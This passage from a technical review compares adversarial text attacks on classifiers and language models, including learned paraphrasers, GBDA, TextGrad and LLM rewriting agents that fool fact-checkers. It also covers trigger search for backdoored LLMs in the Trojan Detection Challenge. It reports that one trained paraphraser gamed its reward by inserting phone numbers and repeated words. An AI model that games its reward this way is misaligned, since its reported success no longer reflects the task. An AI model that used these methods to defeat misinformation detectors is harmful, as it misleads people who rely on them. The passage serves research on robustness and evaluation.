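This is stronger evidence for learned attackers than any of the Gumbel Attack results. The paraphraser used about as many queries as TextFooler, but its success rate was 18 percentage points higher on the film reviews and 37 points higher on the financial texts. It also found an average of 20 successful versions of each film review and 28 of each financial text, not just one. Part of the advantage may come from its freedom to rewrite whole sentences, since the rivals could only replace words. But that freedom was not enough by itself, because the original paraphraser also had it and succeeded on at most 31% of the film reviews and 21% of the financial texts.

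The query counts leave out training. In each epoch, the victim scores one paraphrase of each training text, plus 48 more per text to update a baseline for the reward. Rotten Tomatoes has 8,530 training reviews, so an epoch could take up to about 418,000 queries. The genetic algorithm had a similar success rate but used 464 more queries per text, so the paraphraser would need to attack about 900 reviews to save as many queries as one such epoch uses.

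Training results also varied widely with the random starting point, and the figures above come from the run that did best of three on separate validation data. Elsewhere in the paper, Roth and colleagues give 61.9% and 82.0% as the highest success rates for the two datasets, possibly because those are averages or come from an earlier version. On a third dataset, which sorts questions by the type of answer, they averaged three runs. The paraphraser succeeded on 95.8% of questions with 48 queries, compared with 88.5% for BAE with 32.

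The model learned many ways to earn rewards without paraphrasing. It added phone numbers, repeated "and" until it reached the maximum length, cut sentences short and inserted double negatives. Roth and colleagues introduced the rules on length and linking phrases after seeing such behaviour. Even with all five rules, only 59% of the examples in a small human test on financial news kept their original label, compared with 50% for the most resource-intensive search and 100% for the untrained paraphraser.

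Multiplying the success rates by these shares gives valid success rates of about 52% for the trained paraphraser and 46% for the search that uses the most computation. The comparison is rough because the trained model usually produces several successful versions of a text, and one may be valid even if another is not.

Chen and colleagues combined reward training with greedy search in RL-ATTACK. They trained only the part of BERT that turns its internal vectors into word predictions, about 0.6 million of 109.5 million parameters, and froze the rest. In training, the attacker changes words at random positions and learns which replacements lower the victim's confidence. During an attack, it ranks positions by the effect of deleting each word, then tries up to 40 suggested replacements at each of the top three.

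The table shows after-attack accuracy and the average number of queries for attacks on BERT classifiers. The mismatched part of MNLI uses kinds of text absent from the MNLI training data.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | RL-ATTACK without training | RL-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 4.0% / 60 | 5.7% / 16 | 5.7% / 18 | 2.0% / 13 |
| MNLI, matched | 9.6% / 78 | 7.9% / 19 | 3.0% / 14 | 0.9% / 15 |
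| MNLI, mismatched | 8.3% / 86 | 7.0% / 24 | 2.1% / 32 | 0.8% / 16 |

Training improved the attack on all three. On MNLI, however, the untrained version already had most of the lead over BERT-Attack, which suggests that this lead came from the choice of candidates or the search settings.

The two attacks also worked under different constraints. TextFooler can substitute only synonyms with the same part of speech, while RL-ATTACK can use any item in BERT's vocabulary and has no grammar rule. In one successful attack, RL-ATTACK replaced a full stop with the letter "g", so the sentence ended in "peopleg". The reward formula includes a term for similarity of meaning, but Chen and colleagues gave it no weight in these experiments.

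### Rewriting with large language models

Large language models can rewrite a text from a prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to train a generator. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters in an attack called TREPAT. They found that complete rewrites usually changed too much to be suitable, so TREPAT splits each rewrite into small changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in" and "is resulting in" to "has caused". It then combines these changes by beam search with a width of 5, guided by the victim's confidence.

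Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media platforms accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user. On a long news article, ranking words by deletion uses up this limit before the first substitution. They therefore added a version of BERT-Attack that picks words in random order, to make the comparison fairer to greedy search. TREPAT did best overall, especially on news articles.

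All the attacks had the same query limit and were scored by the same measure, which multiplies success by similarity of meaning and spelling. Their candidate replacements differed, since TREPAT could replace phrases while BERT-Attack replaced words. The results therefore support rewriting phrases when queries are scarce, but do not isolate the benefit of using a large language model.

Przybyła and colleagues also describe XARELLO, an earlier attacker that learns by reinforcement during a series of attacks on one victim model. This can greatly reduce the number of queries it needs later. They warn that the approach may fail if the owner updates the victim model often, since the attacker would have to keep adapting.

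In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked fact-checking systems that look up evidence before judging a claim. One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the first one's instructions after each failure. The models receive only the verdict "true" or "false" and can make 10 queries per claim. Automatic checks reject rewrites that change the central assertion or read badly.

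The attack succeeded on 20.0% to 40.3% of claims against three modern systems, and on 97.0% against an older one that finds evidence by matching words. Without the second model, it succeeded on 14.6% to 35.9% against the modern systems. TextFooler and other attacks on words or characters succeeded on at most 3.9%.

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is lopsided. The older attacks need confidence scores, which the fact-checkers did not provide, so these attacks had to generate examples against substitute models and rely on those examples also fooling the fact-checkers. The language models could adjust their rewrites using the fact-checkers' actual verdicts. A word-level attack that needs only labels, such as PivotAttack, could have used the same 10 verdicts and would have made the comparison more even.

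## Optimising the relaxation afresh for each text

Gumbel Attack relies on a relaxation that supplies gradients and on networks that have to apply what they learned to new texts. An attacker can keep the relaxation and drop the networks by optimising the word probabilities directly for each text, as Guo and colleagues did in their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA). This avoids training the networks, but every text needs its own run of gradient steps.

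### How GBDA works

GBDA changes tokens, the words and pieces of words that a transformer takes as input. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the attacker keeps an n × V matrix Θ. Row i holds a score for every token that could appear at position i, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

All the scores start at zero except those of the original tokens, which start at 12 or 15. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each original token begins with a probability of 76% or 98.5%. A position changes when another token's score overtakes the original's, so the attack has no separate step for choosing which positions to change.

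Each optimisation step draws ten relaxed texts from Θ with the Gumbel-softmax formula and passes them through the victim model. The attack also scores them for fluency and for similarity to the original. It then updates Θ to reduce

L(Θ) = E[ℓ] + λ_lm · NLL + λ_sim · ρ

where

- E is the average over relaxed draws;
- ℓ = max(φ_y − max φ_k + κ, 0), where φ_y is the victim's raw score for the true class y and max φ_k is its highest score for any other class;
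- NLL measures how unlikely a language model finds the text;
- ρ measures how far the text has moved from the original, based on vectors that represent each token in its context;
- λ_lm and λ_sim set the weights of the two penalties.

The first term reaches zero only when a wrong class leads by κ, which Guo and colleagues set to 3, 5 or 10. With two classes, a lead of 5 means the victim gives the wrong class a probability of 99.3%. This margin probably helps the attack succeed despite the relaxation gap, since a real text can do somewhat worse than the blends and still flip the prediction.

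The attack takes 100 steps with the Adam optimiser, which changes each score by up to about 0.3 per step. Over all 100 steps, that is enough to overturn a lead of 12 or 15. The attacker then draws real texts from Θ and tries them on the victim until one works.

Both penalties are soft, so the attack can produce a worse text if that text fools the victim more. At λ_sim = 100, for example, a rise of 0.05 in ρ has the same weight as a change of 5 units in the victim's score. The attack can change any number of tokens.

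### Results with access to the victim

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per task and drew up to 100 real texts from each optimised matrix. In their preprint, BERT's accuracy on AG's News fell from 95.1% to 2.5%. The conference version gives 3.5% for the same test, and shows accuracy falling from 97.3% to 4.4% on Yelp and from 93.0% to 1.8% on IMDB. The accuracy of GPT-2 and XLM, a multilingual transformer, also fell below 10% on all the news and review datasets.

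The relaxation can therefore support a strong attack. This does not show that the networks caused Gumbel Attack's 25% success rate on IMDB, because GBDA can change any number of tokens, choose from the whole vocabulary and try 100 texts, while Gumbel Attack changed two words and had one try.

GBDA also needs far more computation per text. It runs 100 steps with ten draws each, which requires 1,000 forward and backward passes through the victim. This is equivalent to about 3,000 queries, compared with TextFooler's 1,134 on IMDB. Guo and colleagues report about 20 seconds per text, which they consider similar to BERT-Attack. At that speed, attacking the 25,000 IMDB test reviews would take almost six days.

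Later timings were less favourable to GBDA. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reported that it took 11.4 seconds per text on the short film-review phrases of SST-2, compared with 1.7 for BERT-Attack and 1.0 for TextFooler. Short texts favour these two greedy searches because there are few words to rank.

The penalties keep most texts readable, but they do not reliably preserve meaning. In one published example, a premise says that pesticide levels should not exceed official criteria "where available". GBDA changed the hypothesis from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the victim's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. A reader might well agree with the new answer. GBDA also replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona" in a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union.

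For the conference version, Guo and colleagues showed people an original Yelp text beside an altered one and gave them ten seconds to pick the altered text. Participants picked correctly 76.06% of the time for GBDA and 78.04% for BAE (guessing would give 50%). With a little over 3,000 samples, this two-point gap could easily be due to chance. The test measured only how noticeable the changes were, not whether the altered text still deserved its original label.

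### Transfer from GPT-2 to BERT

An optimised matrix Θ can be sampled repeatedly to produce different texts, which makes it useful for attacking a model whose gradients are unavailable. Guo and colleagues optimised Θ against GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 samples per text on BERT. The attack needed only BERT's predicted label, whereas TextFooler and BERT-Attack need confidence scores.

The table shows accuracy after the attack and the average number of queries to BERT. In MNLI, the attacks changed either the premise or the hypothesis, which is the sentence to be judged.

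| Dataset | GBDA from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 8.8% / 107 | 10.6% / 213 | 12.6% / 357 |
| Yelp | 2.6% / 43 | 5.1% / 273 | 6.6% / 743 |
| IMDB | 8.5% / 116 | 11.4% / 454 | 13.6% / 1,134 |
| MNLI matched, hypothesis | 2.3% / 37 | 7.9% / 19 | 9.6% / 78 |
| MNLI matched, premise | 10.8% / 133 | 11.9% / 44 | 25.3% / 152 |
| MNLI mismatched, hypothesis | 1.8% / 30 | 7.0% / 24 | 8.3% / 86 |
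| MNLI mismatched, premise | 13.4% / 159 | 13.7% / 43 | 22.9% / 162 |

GBDA left BERT with the lowest accuracy in every row. It used the fewest queries on the news and review datasets but more than BERT-Attack in all four MNLI tests.

Texts on which the attack fails account for most of GBDA's queries. On AG's News, all 1,000 draws failed for 8.8% of texts, and these texts contribute 88 of the average 107 queries per text. The other texts averaged only about 21 draws. On the matched MNLI premises, failures account for 108 of the average 133 queries. An attacker who stopped sooner would save many queries and lose few successes.

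The large number of draws also makes the attack look stronger. If 1% of the texts drawn from a matrix fool the new model, at least one of 100 draws will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always will. On Yelp, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy to 4.4% using BERT's own gradients and 100 draws, but to 2.6% using only GPT-2's gradients and 1,000 draws. GPT-2's gradients are unlikely to work better against BERT than BERT's own, so the extra draws are the most likely explanation, although the penalty weights may also have differed.

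The query counts leave out the 1,000 forward and backward passes through GPT-2. This omission is fair if the counts are meant to measure the risk of detection or usage against a service's request limit, but not if they are meant to measure computation. The attacker can at least reuse each matrix against several targets. With the same matrices, accuracy on IMDB fell to 13.1% for ALBERT, 12.1% for XLNet and 17.4% for RoBERTa.

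The figures for the older attacks may not come from the same victim classifier. TextFooler's 13.6% and 1,134 queries on IMDB exactly match those Jin and colleagues published for a BERT classifier with an original accuracy of 90.9%, but the classifier in this comparison starts at 93.0%. Guo and colleagues state that they ran the older attacks on classifiers from the TextAttack library, but some of the figures were probably copied from earlier papers.

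Transfer also depends on what the attacker knows about the training data. In the main test, GPT-2 had been trained on the same dataset as BERT. When Guo and colleagues used a GPT-2 trained on IMDB to attack a BERT trained on Yelp, BERT's accuracy fell only to 26.1%, compared with 2.6% in the main test, and the average number of queries rose to 319. The attack lost little effectiveness in the opposite direction, where accuracy fell to 11.1% instead of 8.5%.

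They also found that a lower similarity weight made examples transfer better but changed the text more aggressively. Some of GBDA's strength against unfamiliar models therefore comes from altering the text more.

### Choosing positions and words together

TextGrad, from Hou and colleagues, restores a firm limit on the number of changes. Like Gumbel Attack, it has one set of variables for positions and another for words, but it optimises both at once for a single text. The variable zᵢ is 1 if the attack changes position i and 0 otherwise, while uᵢⱼ is 1 if candidate j goes there. The relaxation lets both take any value from 0 to 1, with two constraints:

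Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ k and Σⱼ uᵢⱼ = 1 at every position

The attack treats these values as probabilities and repeats three operations:

1. Draw 20 real texts, choosing positions according to z and words according to u.
2. Compute the gradient at each text and average the results.
3. Move z and u along the gradient, then project them back to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints.

Suppose that k = 2 and a step has pushed the values at three positions to 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6. These add up to 2.6, so the projection subtracts 0.2 from each, giving 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Because the total is fixed, a word that becomes more useful gains probability and the others lose it.

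The victim model receives only real texts during optimisation, as in the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax. Hou and colleagues also add a penalty for words to which a masked language model assigns low probability. The attack part of the loss drops to zero as soon as the prediction flips, so further optimisation can improve fluency.

TextGrad takes 20 steps and then tries 20 more texts. If all of them fail, it restarts, up to ten times. One run makes 400 forward and backward passes, compared with GBDA's 1,000. On SST-2, it took 3.7 seconds per text, compared with 11.4 for GBDA.

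The table shows success rates against BERT. The greedy search generated candidates by the same method as TextGrad. RTE and QNLI are inference tasks like MNLI.

| Dataset | GBDA | Greedy search | TextGrad | TextGrad without restarts or sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.7% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 78.3% |
| MNLI, matched | 93.4% | 88.2% | 94.1% | 85.4% |
| RTE | 68.2% | 60.7% | 71.9% | 59.0% |
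| QNLI | 63.5% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 55.1% |
| AG's News | 70.3% | 60.4% | 74.5% | 54.2% |

TextGrad beat greedy search by between 3 and 14 points, while GBDA did better than greedy search on three datasets and worse on two. The relaxation alone does not seem to explain TextGrad's lead, because without restarts and sampled texts TextGrad did worse than greedy search on all five datasets (last column). Sampling seems to matter more than restarting, since removing only the restarts lowered TextGrad's results by between 2 and 6 points.

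The greedy search ranked the words once, without re-scoring them after each change. Re-scoring helped in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, so a better greedy search might close much of the gap with TextGrad. TextGrad's advantage over greedy search was largest, in relative terms, when few changes were allowed. When at most 5% of the words in an SST-2 text could be changed, TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of texts and greedy search on 18.0%.

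GBDA's result on AG's News is far below its published figures, which correspond to a success rate of about 96%. Hou and colleagues set its similarity weight to 200 on that dataset because smaller values gave very poor texts. GBDA's reported strength thus depends heavily on a setting the attacker chooses. GBDA was also the only attack in the comparison without a firm limit on how many words it could change; the others could change up to 25%.

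GBDA did much worse than the other attacks against ASCC, a defence that trains a classifier to withstand blends of each word's possible substitutes. Against a BERT model with this defence, GBDA's success rate on SST-2 was 27.7%, compared with 80.5% for greedy search and 92.0% for TextGrad. This is probably because the defence made the model's response to blends a poor guide to its response to real words. GBDA takes its gradients from blends, whereas the other two attacks evaluate real texts.

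Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, replace pieces within a word so that the result resembles a typing error. As a compromise, their attack scores each relaxed text both as a blend of tokens and after rounding to real tokens, then adds the two losses. The first loss helps the optimiser explore, and the second penalises solutions that work only as blends.

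### What TextGrad's successes are worth

In Hou and colleagues' own figures, TextGrad's examples transferred less well than BAE's in five of the six pairings of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, although they write that TextGrad transferred better than the other attacks in nearly all cases. Examples made against ALBERT fooled BERT 49.7% of the time with TextGrad and 53.4% with BAE. TextGrad transferred better than the greedy search with the same candidates in four of the six pairings.

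Human readers also disagreed with the original label for most of TextGrad's successes. Four annotators labelled 100 SST-2 texts that both TextGrad and BAE had altered successfully. Their labels matched the original class for 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.8% of BAE's, and since SST-2 has only two classes, the rest matched the fooled classifier's prediction. If these texts are typical, TextGrad's success rate on SST-2 falls from 93.5% to about 41% when only texts that keep their original class are counted.

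To avoid changing a text's meaning, TextGrad replaced only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and it removed antonyms listed in WordNet. But its candidates came from a masked language model, so, as with BERT-Attack, a substitute could fit the sentence and still change its meaning. Low perplexity, which means that a language model finds the text predictable, does not prevent this either. TextGrad had the lowest perplexity of all the attacks on SST-2 with BERT, partly because it used GPT-2 to pick the most fluent of its successful texts and the evaluation used a larger model of the same family.

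### The probabilistic attack on categorical data

Xu and colleagues designed their attack, PCAA, for any input made of categories, including gene sequences and system logs. It works much like GBDA, but its penalty is meant to limit the number of changes. If πᵢ is the probability that feature i keeps its original value, the penalty applies when

Σᵢ −log πᵢ

exceeds a threshold ζ. The expected number of changes is Σᵢ (1 − πᵢ), which is never larger than this sum, so keeping the sum below ζ also keeps the expected number of changes below ζ.

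The sum poorly approximates the number of changes once they become likely. Changing one feature with a probability of 99% adds 4.6 to the sum, while changing two features with a probability of 50% each adds only 1.4. The penalty therefore favours several uncertain changes over one certain change. PCAA compensates by repeating the optimisation with different thresholds and drawing 100 samples each time. A sample counts as a success only if it fools the victim and stays within the actual limit.

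Here are the results on AG's News, against a classifier that reads characters. Each cell gives the success rate and the average time.

| Attack | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search guided by gradients | 32.4% / 0.4 s | 56.1% / 0.5 s | 72.3% / 0.9 s |
| Greedy Attack, as Xu and colleagues ran it | 41.2% / 15.3 s | 66.3% / 15.5 s | 86.6% / 15.9 s |
| All combinations at the chosen positions | 41.2% / 15.3 s | 75.9% / 356 s | over 10 hours |
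| PCAA | 46.3% / 16.0 s | 76.7% / 19.2 s | 90.2% / 17.4 s |

PCAA matched the search over all combinations in a small fraction of the time when it made three changes. It also beat the paper's version of Greedy Attack by up to 10 percentage points. On the log data, where each feature has 1,103 possible values, PCAA with five changes was stronger and faster than Greedy Attack, reaching 96.6% in 14.6 seconds compared with 91.2% in 43.2 seconds. On the gene data, where each feature has only five values, PCAA was stronger but slower, reaching 92.9% in 3.0 seconds compared with 83.7% in 0.9 seconds.

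Greedy Attack is slower in these tests than it needs to be. Its average time rises by only 0.6 seconds between one change and five, to 15.9 seconds, so it spends nearly all of that time ranking positions. Xu and colleagues rank them by trying all 70 possible values at each position instead of a single mask. With the original single-mask ranking, five changes would take about 1 second.

PCAA's lead with one change is also hard to explain as better optimisation, because the searches tried every value at every position and kept the one with the highest loss. In a four-class task, the change with the highest loss can occasionally fail to flip the label when another change would, but this should be rare. A lead of 5 points suggests some other difference in how the attacks were run.

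Xu and colleagues did not include GBDA in the comparison. Their results suggest that optimising a distribution works better than a single greedy pass when features have many possible values, but they don't show that one Gumbel-softmax attack is better than another.

### Use in adversarial training

Per-input optimisation suits adversarial training in one respect: there is no attacker network to retrain as the classifier changes.

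Hou and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with a five-step version of TextGrad. Accuracy under the full TextGrad attack rose from 6.0% to 50.6%, and accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.0% to 33.9%. Accuracy on unattacked text fell from 93.1% to 80.4%. Training with TextFooler instead kept accuracy on unattacked text at 88.2% and gave 49.7% accuracy under TextFooler, but only 16.0% under TextGrad.

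Since readers disagreed with the original label for most of TextGrad's examples, some of the lost accuracy may come from training the classifier on wrong labels. Xu and colleagues used only synonyms when they trained classifiers on IMDB with PCAA. The LSTM's error rate under PCAA fell from 92.3% to 33.9%, while its error rate on unaltered reviews rose only from 15.5% to 18.6%.

### Relaxation and greedy search on large language models

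Researchers also search for inputs that make a large language model produce a given output, for example to test security or find hidden behaviour. Many use greedy coordinate gradient, a 2023 method that builds on HotFlip. According to *ADAPT* (2026), a study of inputs that activate particular features inside a model, the method uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then makes candidate texts from them. It adopts a swap only after testing it with real tokens. GBDA also uses gradients, but tests real tokens only at the end.

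The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 gave a direct comparison. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, each of which made the model produce one of 100 known outputs, and asked contestants to recover the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores from 0 to 1. Recall measures how closely the proposed triggers resemble the planted ones, and the forcing score measures how well the proposed triggers produce the required output.

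| Method | Recall | Forcing score |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The standard versions of relaxation and greedy search were almost equally poor. The winning team's tuned greedy search was far better at forcing outputs, so tuning mattered much more than the choice between the two methods. However, the table has no comparably tuned version of GBDA. Most contestants reached forcing scores close to 1, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could find working triggers. No method recovered the planted triggers well, given that sentences sampled at random from similar text would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17.

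*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) got much better results with a relaxation. Its method, SODA, uses the probabilities a language model gave for its output to reconstruct the text the model received. SODA replaces each input token with a softmax blend but adds no Gumbel noise. After every step it rounds the blends to real tokens and checks whether they reproduce the output. It also shrinks the scores towards zero and periodically restarts the optimiser to escape dead ends.

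SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of 1 to 10 tokens from a model with 33 million parameters, about four times the rate of the next-best method. The rivals included greedy coordinate gradient with a similar limit on computing time. SODA's success rate fell from 98.5% for five-token inputs to 13.6% for ten-token inputs. On a model with 3 billion parameters and a vocabulary three times as large, it recovered 42.4% of five-token inputs and no ten-token inputs.

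The task suits a relaxation unusually well. The original text reproduces the probabilities exactly, so a real text achieves the lowest possible loss and blends of tokens offer less advantage. The full set of probabilities also guides the optimiser much more than a class label would. For inputs of up to three tokens, Skapars and colleagues recovered at least 94% of the inputs using all the probabilities for 100 output tokens, but only 17% using the output text alone.

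Work on improving prompts has been less favourable to Gumbel-softmax. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) found that it performed worse than a method that optimises real prompts directly, and attributes the difference to biased gradients. *BayesPO* (2026) avoids relaxation because converting blends back to tokens can distort which prompts the method samples. Instead, it uses gradients to propose changes to real tokens, then accepts or rejects each change by a random rule that corrects for errors in the gradient.

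The methods are hard to rank from such results because researchers test them on different models, with different objectives and added improvements. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, therefore built a common framework and compared 14 optimisers with equal computation. They found that some rarely used methods outperformed the current defaults. They also note that greedy coordinate gradient arose from small modifications to an earlier algorithm. Language models trained to write adversarial inputs are the modern counterpart of Gumbel Attack's networks. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the same trade-off for them, in that each input takes less computation to produce but training takes a lot.

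## Random and nearest-neighbour baselines, and what makes a comparison fair

A high success rate may be due more to an easy test than to a good search. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) adapted a successful attack on image classifiers to text and found that replacing words at random often worked nearly as well.

The DiscreteZOO attack estimates a gradient from the victim's outputs. For each word, it tries a sample of nearby words and records how much each one changes the victim's score. It combines these changes into a direction in embedding space, moves the original word's embedding in that direction and substitutes the closest real word. If a sampled word already flips the prediction, the attack stops there.

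Berger and colleagues compared DiscreteZOO with the searches from the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, and with four much simpler methods:

- One random substitute per word: the attacker visits the words in random order, tries one random substitute for each and keeps it if the score improves.
- Repeated random substitution: the attacker does the same but keeps going round the text until the prediction flips or the queries run out.
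- Farthest substitute: the attacker always tries the least similar word that the rules allow.
- Closest substitute: the attacker always tries the most similar one.

Under the strict rules, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the two words' embeddings had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The altered text also had to score at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which measures similarity between sentences. The looser rules lowered both thresholds to 0.7. Without rules, an attack could use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours.

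These are the results for BERT on short film reviews (MR). The middle columns give the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Method | Strict rules | Looser rules | No rules | Words changed without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, re-scored after each change | 20.6% / 35 | 84.6% / 209 | 100% / 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% / 30 | 78.8% / 68 | 99.8% / 148 | 16.4% |
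| Random order, best substitute | 16.8% / 12.5 | 76.7% / 55 | 99.6% / 173 | 20.2% |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% / 33 | 60.5% / 66 | 97.9% / 119 | 17.8% |
| Repeated random substitution | 17.3% / 15.1 | 63.9% / 18 | 98.7% / 16 | 37.5% |
| Farthest substitute | 12.3% / 5 | 36.1% / 8 | 78.3% / 11 | 27.1% |
| One random substitute per word | 11.5% / 5 | 33.6% / 8.5 | 68.3% / 12 | 50.6% |
| Closest substitute | 11.1% / 5 | 27.0% / 9 | 55.5% / 13 | 30.0% |

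Under the strict rules, greedy search beat repeated random substitution by only 3.3 percentage points and used more than twice as many queries. Particle swarm used about 2,456 queries per text and reached only 22.0%. Most reviews probably had no adversarial example that the rules allowed, so a better search would have failed on them too.

Without constraints, nearly every search succeeded nearly every time, so the success rate isn't useful for comparing them. They differed in how much of the text they changed. In a 20-word review, greedy search changed about two words, while repeated random substitution changed seven or eight. The random method would probably fail on most reviews if a test allowed only two changes, and greedy search would probably fail on most if it allowed only 20 queries.

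The methods differ most under the looser rules, where greedy search is 21 points ahead of repeated random substitution. Berger and colleagues conclude that search is not always necessary. Their results support this at the two extremes but not in between, and the results for the looser rules appear only in an appendix.

Choosing the farthest substitute takes no queries, yet it beat a random choice by 10 points when no rules were applied. The most distant words the rules allow are evidently the most effective, and probably also the most likely to change the meaning.

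### Why the gap depends on the candidate set

The embeddings in these tests cover 65,713 tokens. At a similarity of 0.9 or more, a token has 0.72 neighbours on average, and the tokens that have any neighbours have 2.63. About 27% of tokens (0.72 / 2.63) therefore have at least one. At that rate, a 20-word review contains five or six words that an attack can change, and the number of possible versions is roughly

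(1 + 2.63)⁵·⁵ ≈ 1,200

Particle swarm made enough queries to test each of these versions twice. With 50 substitutes for every word, there would be about 10³⁴ versions. The estimate of 1,200 is rough because the averages are for the vocabulary, not the words in actual reviews, and because the other two rules remove more substitutes.

When there are so few substitutes to try, ranking the words can take more queries than it saves. On SNLI under the strict rules, re-scored greedy search needed an average of 7 queries. Ranking by deletion needed 26, because it tests every word, including those with no substitute.

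A simple model shows how choice becomes more valuable as the candidate set grows. Suppose that each substitute moves the victim's score towards the wrong class by a random amount, normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the attacker keeps it only if it helps. These are the average gains per word:

| Candidates per word | One random candidate | Best candidate | Difference |
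|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.54 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 2.25 | 1.85 |

Suppose also that the prediction flips when the gains add up to 4. With 50 candidates per word, an attacker who tries them all changes about two words and makes about 100 queries. An attacker who picks at random makes about ten queries and keeps half of the substitutes, and so changes about five words. Both succeed, as in the tests without rules, but the random attacker makes fewer queries and changes more words. With a single candidate per word, the two attackers do the same thing, and a trained perturber network would have no advantage either.

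### Rules that reverse the ranking of methods

Whether DiscreteZOO does better than ranking by deletion depends on which rules are used. It won by 3.4 points under the strict rules and lost by 18.3 points under the looser ones. On SNLI, it had the highest success rate of all the methods under the strict rules, at 21.2%, but under the looser rules it reached 81.7%, compared with 87.3% for a random word order.

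Published comparisons often change the rules and the search together. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than an earlier paper had for a genetic algorithm. But TextFooler accepted substitutes with a similarity of 0.5, while the threshold for the genetic algorithm was 0.75. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran both searches under the same rules against BERT on short film reviews:

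| Rules | TextFooler's greedy search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% / 77 queries | 95.0% / 3,226 queries |
| Stricter | 10.6% / 27 queries | 12.0% / 4,432 queries |

The genetic algorithm did slightly better under both sets of rules but took over 40 times as many queries. Changing the rules made a difference of about 80 points, compared with at most 4 for changing the search. The 2020 paper's comparison of Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack has the same weakness, because the two attacks drew on different dictionaries.

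### How many successes are real

Morris and colleagues also asked people whether altered texts had kept the meaning of the originals, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic algorithm, although both attacks were meant to preserve meaning. In one TextFooler example, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker detected new errors in 38% of the altered texts.

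They then tightened TextFooler's rules until readers, on average, more or less agreed that the meaning was preserved. This required a minimum similarity of 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, plus a grammar check. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews and from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB. The word threshold mattered most. Without it, the success rate on short reviews was 52.9%.

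Berger and colleagues used the same 0.9 threshold for words in their strict setting. The rules that readers accept are therefore close to those that leave almost nothing to search, so it is hard to design a test that is both valid and informative.

Nearby words are seldom synonyms, which is part of the difficulty. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined words that TextFooler had replaced in news items. Each word's 30 nearest neighbours included an average of only 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, but of 26,600 replacements it made, 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee also used WordNet to identify synonyms, so their counts may miss acceptable words that it does not list.

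How many successes are invalid depends on what readers have to judge. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, combined human ratings of single substitutions with a probability calculation and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. But a review can change its meaning and keep its label, for example if "film" becomes "song". Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people for the sentiment of original and altered reviews:

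| Texts | Readers who chose the original label |
|---|---|
| Original texts | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% |

Readers guessing between two labels would be right 50% of the time, so BAE's changes removed most of the information about sentiment. TextFooler's changes did little harm by this measure, even though its texts looked altered to readers 61.5% of the time. All the texts had at most 50 words, and longer ones might give different results.

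The gap can be much wider when attackers rewrite whole sentences. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite false claims to fool a fact-checking model. A strategy of dropping details succeeded on 78.40% of claims (294 successes), but on only 0.27% (one success) after an automatic check removed rewrites that no longer made the original false claim.

### What a fair test of a learned attacker needs

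A fair comparison gives the learned attacker and its rivals the same candidate sets, filters and limit on changed words. Without that limit, an attacker can make up for poor choices by changing more of the text. The test should use candidate sets of several sizes, because differences between methods are hard to see when a set is so small that there is little to choose from, or so large that every method succeeds.

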